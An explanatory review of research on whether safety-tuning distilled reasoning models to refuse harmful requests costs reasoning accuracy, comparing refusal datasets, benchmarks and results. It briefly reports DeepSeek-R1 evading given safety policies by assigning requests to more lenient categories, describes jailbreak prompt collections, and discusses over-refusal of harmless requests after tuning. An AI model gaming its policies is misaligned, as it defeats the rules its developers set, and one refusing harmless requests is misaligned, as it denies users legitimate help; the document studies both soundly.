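# Does Restoring Refusals Make Small-Team Reasoning Models Worse at Reasoning?

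## How small teams build reasoning models and why these stop refusing

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI released an early one, o1, in September 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a rival, DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone could download. Over the same winter, university groups began to build reasoning models for a few hundred dollars or less. They took an open model and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on solutions that a stronger reasoning model had written. The resulting models do well at competition mathematics, but they also comply with many harmful requests that an ordinary chat model would decline.

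To restore refusals, a team fine-tunes the model again on harmful requests paired with safe responses, a step called safety tuning. Some researchers have measured large losses of reasoning accuracy after this step and call the loss a safety tax. Others report almost no loss.

### The recipe

Developers of open models often release both a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned model, which has been trained further so that it follows requests in conversation and usually declines harmful ones. Many small teams start from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

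The team then collects hard questions and has a stronger reasoning model, the teacher, solve them. Each response the team keeps has a thinking trace, which contains the model's rough working between special tags, followed by an answer. In an example from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a model counts the letter r in "raspberry" and gets two. The researchers stop it from ending the trace and insert the word "Wait", and it recounts and gets three.

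Supervised fine-tuning, the training itself, is imitation. For a question x and a worked response made of tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁, y₂, …, the procedure adjusts the model's weights θ to lower the quantity

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which means making each token of the worked response more probable, given the question and everything before it. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. Nothing in the formula checks whether the solution is right, and the s1 team did not insist on it. They wanted the model to pick up the process of reasoning, and by their own grading only 53.6% of the solutions in their first training set were correct.

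Muennighoff and colleagues began with 59,029 questions and removed any that were badly formatted or that two ordinary Qwen models could already solve. From the remaining 24,496 they chose 1,000, spread over some 50 subjects and weighted towards long thinking traces. Training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end graphics processors, which is about seven GPU-hours, or a few tens of dollars at cloud prices, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). The first version, s1, was trained to imitate a Google Gemini model. A week after its release, the team had DeepSeek-R1 solve the same 1,000 questions and used its solutions to train s1.1, which is the better model and the one safety researchers adopted.

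Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used even fewer examples. They cut tens of millions of candidate mathematics problems down to 817, keeping those that even strong reasoning models often failed. The worked solutions came from human experts and several models, including DeepSeek-R1. They used full fine-tuning, which can change every weight in the model. They argue that so few examples are enough because the model already learned the mathematics in its original training, and the examples only draw it out. Their best evidence is that an older Qwen model of the same size, trained on the same 817 examples, scored 10.0% on a hard mathematics test, against 57.1% for the newer one. If they are right, a thousand examples can change how a model behaves in general while teaching it very little, and this should apply to its refusals as much as to its mathematics.

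NovaSky, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, used more data. It had the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview solve coding, mathematics and science problems, checked the solutions against known answers and unit tests, and trained its own model on the roughly 17,000 that passed. Training cost under $450, according to *Sky-T1*, the January 2025 post that announced the model.

Unlike the other models, the R1-Distill models did not come from a small team. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek fine-tuned six open Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, about 600,000 of them reasoning problems, and released the resulting models. Academic groups who want a strong reasoning model to experiment on often download one of these and go straight to safety tuning. All four kinds are distilled reasoning models, which here means smaller models that learned to reason by imitating a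 stronger model's solutions.

The table lists the scores each maker reported for its own models on AIME 2024, the 30 problems from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination for high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing almost never works.

| Model | Starting model | Examples | Source of solutions | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
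| s1.1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 26.7% | 56.7% |
| LIMO-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 | Human experts and several models | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| Sky-T1-32B-Preview | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.7% | 43.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 800,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | not reported | 72.6% |

### What happens to the refusals

A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request, a behavior that instruction-tuned models learn in training. The s1, LIMO and Sky-T1 training sets consist mostly of mathematics, science and code, and nearly every example works through a question to an answer. None of the three recipes includes a step to preserve refusals. DeepSeek put its flagship model, R1, through a late round of reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which a safety model, trained on 106,000 labelled prompts, scored its responses,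 while the R1-Distill models received only supervised fine-tuning.

To measure the damage, researchers use judge models to read thousands of long responses. A judge model such as Meta's Llama Guard reads a request and its response, then labels the response safe or unsafe. The safety rate is the share of responses labeled safe, and the harmful score is the share labeled harmful. *SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested four automatic judges against human labels on 272 responses from reasoning models. Llama Guard, the best of the four, agreed with the humans 88.2% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a plain search for stock refusal phrases. Llama Guard's error rate of about one label in eight matters a good deal when two models differ by three points, though hardly at all when they differ by 40.

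The measured safety rate also depends on whether the judge reads the thinking trace, the answer, or both. Jiang and colleagues used Llama Guard to label the traces and answers of DeepSeek's R1 models separately on a set of plainly harmful requests. Both parts were labeled safe in 41.1% of responses, and another 22.4% had an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer. Scoring only the final answers would therefore give a safety rate of 63.5%, while requiring both parts to be safe would give 41.1% for the same responses.

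The most quoted before-and-after figures come from *Safety Tax* (March 2025), in which Huang, Hu and colleagues gave the accuracy loss its name. They asked each model 1,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails, a public collection, and used the collection's own moderation model to judge the answers. Qwen-32B-Instruct had a harmful score of 16.7, compared with 60.4 for s1.1-32B, 50.7 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 29.5 for LIMO-32B.

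Training on a thousand worked solutions more than tripled the harmful score of s1.1's starting model. But LIMO began from the same model, trained on nearly as many examples, and ended with half the harmful score of s1.1, so the amount of reasoning data can't be the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues observe that the models with higher reasoning accuracy also had higher harmful scores, but three models are weak evidence for a general rule.

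Huang and colleagues state that all three reasoning models were built from Qwen-32B-Instruct, but DeepSeek lists the base version, Qwen2.5-32B, as the starting model for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The rise from 16.7 to 50.7 for R1-Distill therefore doesn't compare the same model before and after reasoning training. R1-Distill did not lose the instruction-tuned version's refusals, because it never had that version's training.

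Jiang and colleagues ran a wider survey, testing 12 reasoning models on two sets of requests with Llama Guard as judge. The version of StrongREJECT they used has 310 requests that plainly violate usage policies. They also sampled 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, in which a language model has disguised harmful requests with tricks learned from real users. Safety rates ranged from 19.2% to 97.1% on StrongREJECT and from 46.4% to 67.2% on WildJailbreak, and no model did well on both.

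On StrongREJECT, the six R1-Distill models scored between 19.2% (the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters) and 55.3% (the largest, with 70 billion), while the full R1 scored 84.7%. R1's extra safety training may not explain the whole difference, because R1 is also about ten times the size of the largest distilled model. Sky-T1-32B-Flash, which is closely related to the Berkeley model above, scored 51.4%. QwQ-32B-Preview, which supplied the solutions for Sky-T1-32B-Preview and is the same size, scored 97.1%, the best of the 12. Jiang and colleagues list both Sky-T1-32B-Flash and QwQ as built from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. A model can evidently learn long reasoning and still refuse plain harmful requests, and something in the cheap training method weakens those refusals.

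A survey of finished models can show low safety rates, but not how safe each model was before. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing this by testing 32 open models, including R1-Distill models and their starting models. They conclude that simple distillation of reasoning brings "a systematic degradation of safety alignment". Their abstract says only that it "may" do so, and this caution is warranted because distillation made a model safer in some of their tests. One model that became safer was the base Qwen2.5-32B, which fits the point about R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, since a base model has few refusals to lose.

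The loss of refusals also seems to be only partial. Jiang and colleagues got the safest responses from the R1 models by making them skip the thinking trace entirely, without retraining them.

### Putting a number on the safety tax

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, write the safety tax as a formula. Let A be a model's average score on harmless reasoning problems. The change that safety tuning brings is

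Δ = A(after safety tuning) − A(before safety tuning).

If Δ is negative, the tax is the size of the drop; otherwise it is zero. A reasoning model whose score falls from 60% to 55% has a Δ of −5 and a tax of 5 points. The "before" score is that of the finished reasoning model, so a safety-tuned model can have a large tax and still reason better than the chat model it was originally built from.

The value of A depends on the test. Apart from AIME 2024, these recur in the literature:

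- MATH-500 has 500 competition mathematics problems of mixed difficulty.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Experts with doctorates in the relevant field scored 69.7%.
- LiveCodeBench takes programming problems from contest websites. Its size depends on the range of dates a group chooses.
- HumanEval asks for 164 short Python functions and runs each against unit tests.
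- MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on general and academic knowledge.

Safety tuning can also cause over-refusal, where the model turns down harmless requests, often ones that only sound dangerous. None of these tests would catch that. XSTest measures it with 250 harmless prompts like "how do I kill a Python process", alongside 200 unsafe ones for contrast.

Scores on small tests are noisy. On AIME, one problem is worth 3.3 points. When NovaSky added coding examples to an early training mix, their model's AIME score fell from 43.3% to 36.7%, a difference of two problems. They attributed the drop to code and mathematics requiring different kinds of reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues found that scores can shift noticeably between runs of the same model on identical settings, because a tiny numerical difference early in a long thinking trace can lead to a different answer.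 Researchers usually address this by asking each question many times and averaging the results. DeepSeek drew 64 responses per AIME problem, and Ye and colleagues drew 16.

Averaging does not remove differences between laboratories, which can be larger than the safety taxes in dispute. Four groups have published a MATH-500 score for the same untouched starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Muennighoff and colleagues measured 84.0%, Ye and colleagues measured 79.4%, the model card for NovaSky's *Sky-T1-32B-Preview* lists 76.2%, and Huang and colleagues measured 65.2%. Chance cannot produce a 19-point gap on 500 problems. The groups must have prompted the model or graded its answers differently, so a safety tax is meaningful only when one group has tested a model in the same way before and after its refusals were restored.

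## The case that restoring refusals costs reasoning accuracy

In early 2025, Huang and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested three distilled reasoning models before and after training them to refuse. They tuned each model once on each of two sets of refusals, and reasoning accuracy fell in all six cases. In the worst case for which they report an average across several tests, it fell by almost half. They concluded that developers who train a model to reason and then train it to refuse must give up some of its reasoning ability.

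### The Georgia Tech experiments

Jiang and colleagues built SafeChain, a safety dataset whose refusals come with long thinking traces, and reported that tuning on it made models safer and raised some of their reasoning scores. Huang and colleagues doubted that safety tuning was so harmless and began their experiments to check that result.

The researchers based their procedure on DeepSeek's account of how it made R1, but simplified it to two stages, reasoning training followed by safety tuning. They skipped the first stage by downloading models that other groups had already trained to reason (s1.1-32B, LIMO-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B). For the second stage, they used two datasets, each containing 1,000 harmful requests paired with responses.

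The researchers built the first set, DirectRefusal, by taking requests and refusals from an existing collection and giving every example the same thinking trace, "I should not answer this question!" A short refusal follows. The second set is a sample of SafeChain's harmful requests, with traces that run to several paragraphs and differ by request. When a user asks for classified details of FBI investigations, for instance, the trace covers the user's possible motives, the law, and the harm a leak could do before arriving at a polite refusal. Neither set contains harmless requests.

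The training was full fine-tuning for five epochs (passes through the set) at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. On eight high-end graphics processors it took ten minutes for DirectRefusal and about 15 for SafeChain. These are the results for s1.1-32B, in percent:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct (starting model) | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
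| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 31 points, a drop too large to be explained by chance. On MATH-500, the number of problems the model solved fell from 458 to 244. On GPQA, where guessing gets about 25%, the model's margin over guessing shrank by more than two-thirds.

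The seven-point loss with SafeChain is less certain. It reflects three fewer correct answers on AIME, 14 fewer on GPQA and 21 fewer on MATH-500. Any one of these differences could be partly luck, but the fact that all three go in the same direction is some evidence of a real loss.

Huang and colleagues also asked all three versions of the model what the "f word" is in Spanish. The original s1.1 thought for hundreds of words and found a Spanish vulgarity that starts with f. The version tuned on DirectRefusal declined to answer. The version tuned on SafeChain didn't refuse, but concluded that no such word exists and listed some other Spanish swear words. The researchers suggest that its weakened reasoning may have led it to the wrong answer. This is only one example, but it doesn't fit well with the view that models lose accuracy in exchange for safety, because the SafeChain version did worse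 on the question and still gave an answer that the judge model marked as harmful.

For the other two models they report only GPQA and the harmful score:

| Model | GPQA before | GPQA after DirectRefusal | GPQA after SafeChain | Harmful score before | Harmful score after DirectRefusal | Harmful score after SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
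| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.5 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5 | 34.8 | 41.4 | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

DirectRefusal lowered the accuracy of both R1-Distill and LIMO by about 15 points. With SafeChain, R1-Distill's accuracy fell by the equivalent of only two questions. Huang and colleagues guess that SafeChain did less damage because its responses, which came from another model in the R1 family, probably resemble what R1-Distill would have written anyway.

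### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Huang and colleagues infer from these two tables that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety, at least when a developer trains for one and then the other. The three models learned to reason from different data, so the loss of accuracy is not specific to one set of reasoning data. In all three, the refusal set that improved safety more also reduced accuracy more, as one would expect if the two abilities compete for the same weights.

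But with only two refusal sets, each model provides a single comparison, and the sets differ in more than the safety they produce. DirectRefusal teaches a model to stop thinking after one sentence, which could plausibly make refusals firmer and also disrupt the long chains of thought that competition mathematics needs. The safer set would then reduce accuracy more, even if safety itself had no effect on accuracy.

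LIMO's results are harder to reconcile with a trade-off. After tuning on SafeChain, it lost eight points on GPQA and its harmful score rose from 29.5 to 30.5, so it became less accurate without becoming safer. (Eight points is 16 questions on this test, so the true loss could be a good deal smaller.) Huang and colleagues say that R1-Distill's small accuracy loss still fits the trade-off because its harmful score also fell by less than the other models' did. It did fall by less than s1.1's, but LIMO's didn't fall at all.

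The amount of accuracy lost for a given gain in safety also varies a lot. For a ten-point reduction in harmful score, R1-Distill lost 1.2 points of GPQA accuracy with SafeChain, while LIMO lost 5.2 points with DirectRefusal. A real trade-off needn't have a constant rate, but a spread this wide suggests that much of the loss depends on how well the data suits the model.

If safety tuning merely undid the reasoning training, s1.1 should have returned to about the level of its starting model, Qwen-32B-Instruct, which scored 65.2% on MATH-500 and had a harmful score of only 16.7. After DirectRefusal, s1.1 scored 48.8%, well below a chat model that already refused most harmful requests. A defender of the trade-off can reply that DirectRefusal lowered the harmful score much further, to 0.8, and that a larger loss of accuracy should be expected in return. That may be so, but the result fits just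 as well with the idea that five passes of full fine-tuning on 1,000 near-identical thinking traces damage a model, whatever the traces are about.

Tuning s1.1 with the same settings on 1,000 harmless examples with the same short, fixed trace could separate these explanations. If accuracy fell just as far, safety would not be the cause. Huang and colleagues did not run such a control. They also did not test reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used for its late round of safety training on R1, and they say their findings may or may not carry over to it.

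### The 2026 replication

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, found even larger losses on a smaller model, s1.1-7B. The replication is not independent, because Tiansheng Huang, the first author of the 2025 paper, is the second author here. The team also kept the earlier settings of full fine-tuning, five epochs and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, but added a wider choice of refusal sets.

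Besides DirectRefusal, Xie and colleagues used STAR-1, whose makers report almost no loss of reasoning accuracy, and R1-ACT. R1-ACT has 959 examples, 100 of them harmless. Each example's thinking trace begins with a description of the request, followed by a judgment of whether it is harmful. If it is, the trace ends with a stock sentence and the answer is blank. Xie and colleagues tested the resulting models on GPQA, MATH-500, MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems. The safety rate below is an average over three sets of harmful requests, and the harmful score comes from BeaverTails, as in the earlier paper.

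| Model | GPQA | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Average accuracy | Safety rate | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 39.9 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 38.3 | 55.1 |
| After DirectRefusal | 25.8 | 10.2 | 26.6 | 11.5 | 18.5 | 99.5 | 1.2 |
| After STAR-1 | 31.3 | 54.3 | 66.3 | 11.0 | 40.7 | 98.4 | 17.1 |
| After R1-ACT | 24.7 | 20.0 | 35.2 | 4.3 | 21.1 | 98.4 | 40.0 |

These are the most dramatic figures in the literature supporting the view that restoring refusals harms reasoning. A model that had solved four in five grade-school problems solved about one in four after ten minutes of training on refusals. Even training on STAR-1, which was supposed to do little harm to reasoning, lowered accuracy by 17 points.

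Yet the same table is evidence against a fixed tradeoff between safety and accuracy. STAR-1 and R1-ACT reached the same safety rate, 98.4%, but R1-ACT reduced accuracy more than twice as much. R1-ACT also left the model with far more harmful answers on BeaverTails. So here the dataset that reduced accuracy more improved safety less, the reverse of the pattern in the 2025 paper.

Some of the scores are also too low to take at face value. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so random guessing would get around 10%. The 4.3% score after R1-ACT suggests that the model often gave no usable answer, and the 5,000-token cap on each response may have contributed.

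Xie and colleagues also checked the original 2025 experiment by tuning s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal again. The model's average accuracy, over a slightly different group of tests, fell from 68.4% to 47.0%. The GPQA results were similar in the two papers, with accuracy falling from 58.6% to 35.4% in the 2025 paper and from 60.1% to 35.4% in the 2026 paper. The MATH-500 results differed much more. Accuracy fell 43 points in the 2025 paper, from 91.6% to 48.8%, but only 18 points in the 2026 paper, from 92.6% to 74.4%, even though both used the same model, the same refusals and nominally the same settings. The two papers leave little doubt that this recipe lowers accuracy, but their results differ too much to give the size of the loss even to the nearest ten points.

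Their last piece of evidence looks like a dose-response curve. As Xie and colleagues raised the number of DirectRefusal examples, using subsets of 100, 300 and 600 among others, the 7B model's reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%, as the trade-off predicts. In a separate experiment, they found that ten DirectRefusal examples lifted the safety rate from 38.3% to 89.3%, and that going from ten to 1,000 added only another ten points. Most of the safety gain seems to come from the first few examples, while accuracy keeps falling as more are added. But at a fixed number of epochs, a larger set also means more updates to the weights, so the curve may reflect the amount of training as much as the number of refusals.

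### What other groups have measured

Researchers with no link to Georgia Tech have also found losses. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) repeated the DirectRefusal experiment on three R1-Distill models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning again made the models safer but worse at reasoning, while LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning, avoided most of the loss.

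LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them, doesn't always prevent the tax. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA for all its training, on seven models, and averaged eight responses to every reasoning question. The 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model's average score fell from 67.7% to 62.9% with DirectRefusal, 64.1% with SafeChain and 64.5% with STAR-1. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small reasoning model from Alibaba, lost between three and five points with each of the three sets. These losses are far smaller than those from Georgia Tech, but the measurements are steadier and include STAR-1.

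Lee and colleagues found almost no loss on other models, and a gain on the largest, Qwen3-8B. Its average rose from 76.1% to about 78% or 79% with each of the three sets. With STAR-1, it also gave fewer harmful answers on all three collections of harmful requests they tried. The gain came from GPQA and GSM8K, while AIME and MATH-500 slipped slightly, so it doesn't show that refusals improved the model's mathematics. It does suggest that the trade-off is avoidable, though Qwen3-8B had fewer refusals to restore than most models because it already refused nearly all the plainly harmful requests in StrongREJECT.

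The most recent figures, from November 2026, are close to those for R1-Distill-8B. Sun and colleagues found that STAR-1 lowered average accuracy across five tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge from 65.5% to 61.5% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and from 73.4% to 68.7% for the 14B version. They call the trade-off "fundamental", which seems inconsistent with their claim that their own training method eliminates it.

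All four of the later papers propose a remedy for the safety tax, and a remedy looks better when the untreated model does badly, so the researchers have little reason to search for gentler settings for the recipes they compare against. The exact figures therefore deserve some caution, but this is hardly enough to dismiss losses that so many groups have found on so many models.

Sun and colleagues also partly fill the gap that the 2025 paper left. For comparison with their own method, they trained the R1-Distill models with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, using a reward that depended only on whether the response was safe. The 7B model's safety average rose from 44.0% to 83.5% with PPO and 78.7% with GRPO, while its reasoning average fell by 3.4 and 3.8 points, respectively. The 14B model's reasoning average fell by about one point with either algorithm. The tests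 are so small that a single AIME problem shifts the average by two-thirds of a point, so a one-point loss is hard to distinguish from no loss.

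## The case that small curated safety sets cost little

Between February and April 2025, three research groups released safety sets whose refusals include full thinking traces. Each group tuned R1-Distill models on its set and reported that the models became safer and lost little or no reasoning accuracy.

### Refusals with the thinking left in

Jiang and colleagues released SafeChain in February, shortly before Huang and colleagues coined the term "safety tax". They began with 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, split evenly among four kinds: plain harmful requests, harmful requests disguised as jailbreaks, plain harmless requests, and harmless requests that only look like jailbreaks. The 70-billion-parameter R1-Distill model answered every prompt five times. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard rated all five responses safe, then picked one of the five at random.

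Of the 40,000 examples in SafeChain, 22,112 are harmless requests. Huang and colleagues used only harmful requests from it, so the seven-point loss they measured on s1.1 doesn't show how the full set affects reasoning.

Jiang and colleagues also built a control set that pairs the same 40,000 prompts with safe answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI chat model that writes no thinking trace. They tuned two R1-Distill models on each set. The last two columns show safety rates, and all figures are percentages.

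| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 81.0 | 83.4 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 39.3 | 36.4 | 49.6 |
| After GPT-3.5 answers | 75.7 | 79.4 | 33.3 | 62.2 | 14.5 | 95.2 | 96.8 |
| After SafeChain | 79.5 | 83.6 | 33.3 | 63.4 | 39.6 | 53.4 | 61.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.1 | 86.6 | 16.7 | 45.1 | 40.4 | 46.6 | 48.8 |
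| After GPT-3.5 answers | 69.7 | 70.0 | 16.7 | 51.2 | 17.4 | 98.1 | 97.2 |
| After SafeChain | 74.1 | 83.2 | 43.3 | 54.9 | 40.5 | 62.3 | 62.8 |

Training on the GPT-3.5 answers cut both models' LiveCodeBench scores by more than half, while training on SafeChain left them unchanged. The prompts were identical, so the responses must have caused the drop. Jiang and colleagues think SafeChain did so little harm because its traces resemble the text from which these models learned to reason. But the GPT-3.5 answers both lack traces and come from an unfamiliar model, so their control can't show which difference lowered the scores.

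A defender of the trade-off could easily reply that SafeChain also improved safety much less. The 7B model's safety rate on StrongREJECT rose by 17 points with SafeChain, compared with 59 points with the GPT-3.5 answers.

The large gains on HumanEval are probably not real. The 7B model gained 24 points with SafeChain, but it also gained 23 with the GPT-3.5 answers. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports 73.8% for the same model before any safety tuning, so the starting score of 39.0% looks far too low.

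### A thousand examples out of half a million

The results for STAR-1, released in April, are harder to explain as a trade-off, because the set raises safety about as much as the GPT-3.5 answers did. Wang and colleagues took their cue from s1 and LIMO. If a thousand well-chosen examples can teach a model to reason, they expected a thousand to be enough for safety as well. They built the set in five steps:

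1. They gathered 529,816 harmful prompts from 18 public collections. Removing near-duplicates, along with prompts that resembled the test questions, left 40,961.
2. They sorted harm into eight categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm, and wrote a short policy for each, drawing on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The self-harm policy, for instance, requires the model to refuse instructions, respond with compassion and suggest a helpline. GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, assigned the prompts to categories.
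3. They gave DeepSeek-R1 each prompt with the relevant policy and told it to cite the rules that applied while it was thinking. The finished example leaves the policy out of the prompt, so a model trained on it has to learn to recall the rules unaided. OpenAI had introduced this approach under the name deliberative alignment.
4. GPT-4o scored every response from 0 to 10 on safety, on its use of the relevant rules and on the soundness of its reasoning. Only 2,368 responses, about 6%, got a 10 on all three.
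5. They thinned these to 1,000 by repeatedly removing the most over-represented example.

For the last step, they gave each example x a discard score,

P(x) = (Nₛ / N) × (N_c / N),

where N is the number of examples still in the set, Nₛ is the number from the same collection as x, and N_c is the number in the same category. If either share was below average, the score was zero. They removed the example with the highest score, recalculated, and went on until 1,000 were left.

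In one of the prompts, a user who wants to threaten some witnesses asks where they live. In a trace of about 150 words, R1 recalls that the first rule of the harassment policy requires a refusal, considers whether to offer the user anything else, and decides against it.

Like Huang and colleagues, the STAR-1 team used full fine-tuning for five epochs, but at one-fifth the learning rate. They tuned R1-Distill models of five sizes. In the table, safety is the average safety rate on four sets of harmful requests, and reasoning is the average accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH-500, GPQA, HumanEval and MMLU-Pro.

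| R1-Distill model | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 | −1.2 |
| Qwen-7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 | −3.0 |
| Llama-8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 | −1.1 |
| Qwen-14B | 64.5 | 95.6 | 70.2 | 68.8 | −1.4 |
| Qwen-32B | 68.4 | 96.1 | 74.8 | 76.1 | +1.3 |

On average, safety rose by 40.0 points and reasoning fell by 1.1. All five models ended up safer than the instruction-tuned chat models of the same size.

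Even the 1.1-point loss may overstate the damage. Averaged across the five models, scores on the two largest tests barely changed, falling 0.2 points on MATH-500 and rising 0.2 on MMLU-Pro. About 60% of the overall loss comes from AIME, where the models solved one fewer problem on average and had only one try at each. The three-point loss at 7B is a little more substantial, because that model solved two fewer problems on AIME, nine fewer on GPQA and nine fewer on HumanEval.

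The clearest contrast with the Georgia Tech results is on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which both groups tuned on 1,000 harmful requests. The starting GPQA scores were nearly the same, but the score fell by 15 points when Huang and colleagues used DirectRefusal and rose from 56.6% to 61.6% when Wang and colleagues used STAR-1. The rise amounts to only ten questions and may well be luck, but luck is very unlikely to have hidden a 15-point loss. Both tuned versions refused most harmful requests. So training on a thousand refusals needn't ruin a model's reasoning, though the experiments differ in learning rate as well as in the refusals, and the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

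### What makes STAR-1 work

Wang and colleagues compared STAR-1 with three alternatives on their two smallest models: 1,000 random SafeChain examples, all 40,000 SafeChain examples, and 1,000 examples from their own pool that GPT-4o scored only 7.7 on average.

| Training set | Safety, 1.5B | Reasoning, 1.5B | Safety, 7B | Reasoning, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 44.2 | 45.4 | 60.4 |
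| SafeChain, 1,000 examples | 66.1 | 41.3 | 67.1 | 60.6 |
| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | 71.3 | 40.0 | 70.6 | 59.7 |
| Lower-scored, 1,000 examples | 76.0 | 41.6 | 83.9 | 57.7 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 examples | 90.3 | 43.0 | 93.3 | 57.4 |

A random sample of 1,000 SafeChain examples contains only about 450 harmful requests, which gave STAR-1 an advantage in that comparison. But the full SafeChain contains nearly 18,000, and models trained on it still scored about 20 points lower on safety than those trained on STAR-1. The quality of the examples evidently matters more than their number. Filtering with GPT-4o also raised safety by 14 points on the smaller model and nine on the larger, with no consistent effect on reasoning.

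Wang and colleagues note that STAR-1 preserved reasoning about as well as the full SafeChain, averaging 50.2% across the two models against SafeChain's 49.9%. But the results differed by model: STAR-1 scored three points higher than SafeChain on the 1.5B model and just over two points lower on the 7B model.

The 7B results look like a trade-off, since the model's reasoning score fell with each safer set. But going from the least safe set to the safest raised the safety score by 26 points and lowered the reasoning score by only three. On the 1.5B model the pattern nearly reverses, with STAR-1 best on both safety and reasoning.

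The researchers also removed the thinking traces from STAR-1 and trained on the answers alone. Safety dropped from 90.3% to 54.1% on the 1.5B model, from 93.3% to 79.2% on the 7B model, and from 94.6% to 89.5% on the 8B model, but ordinary chat models became slightly safer without the traces. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models need safety examples that include reasoning. They published only safety scores for this experiment, so it doesn't show whether training on the traces also preserves accuracy. The best evidence on that question is still SafeChain's GPT-3.5 control.

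Adding harmless examples may also help reasoning, though the evidence is slight. Training on STAR-1 makes models refuse some harmless requests, so the team tried adding up to 915 harmless requests worded like the harmful ones. On two of the models, average reasoning accuracy rose from 56.3% to 57.2%.

### Fifteen thousand refusals from R1

Later in April, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reported similar results with a simpler method in *RealSafe-R1*. They had noticed that DeepSeek-R1 often identifies the risks of a harmful request in its reasoning but complies anyway. When they gave R1 written safety policies, it sometimes got around them by assigning a request to a more lenient category. So they chose only prompts that any model should clearly refuse, and told R1 to refuse whenever it identified an obvious risk.

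After discarding responses without a clear refusal, they had 10,000 examples with direct harmful requests and 5,000 with jailbreak prompts. They trained five R1-Distill models on these for one epoch and averaged several responses to each test question. Each cell shows the score before and after training, and the average covers the four tests to its left.

| Size | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Average of the four | TruthfulQA |
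|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 86.3 → 86.4 | 31.0 → 25.3 | 33.7 → 33.3 | 12.1 → 10.2 | 40.8 → 38.8 | 26.8 → 29.9 |
| 7B | 93.7 → 94.9 | 62.2 → 59.1 | 47.9 → 49.3 | 34.3 → 30.7 | 59.5 → 58.5 | 38.5 → 45.8 |
| 8B | 91.3 → 91.7 | 50.6 → 50.6 | 46.5 → 45.8 | 33.1 → 30.1 | 55.4 → 54.6 | 50.8 → 57.2 |
| 14B | 94.9 → 95.9 | 66.7 → 71.4 | 58.6 → 59.3 | 51.8 → 50.0 | 68.0 → 69.1 | 59.8 → 67.0 |
| 32B | 95.9 → 95.7 | 73.6 → 70.1 | 61.5 → 61.5 | 53.0 → 52.4 | 71.0 → 69.9 | 64.3 → 71.9 |

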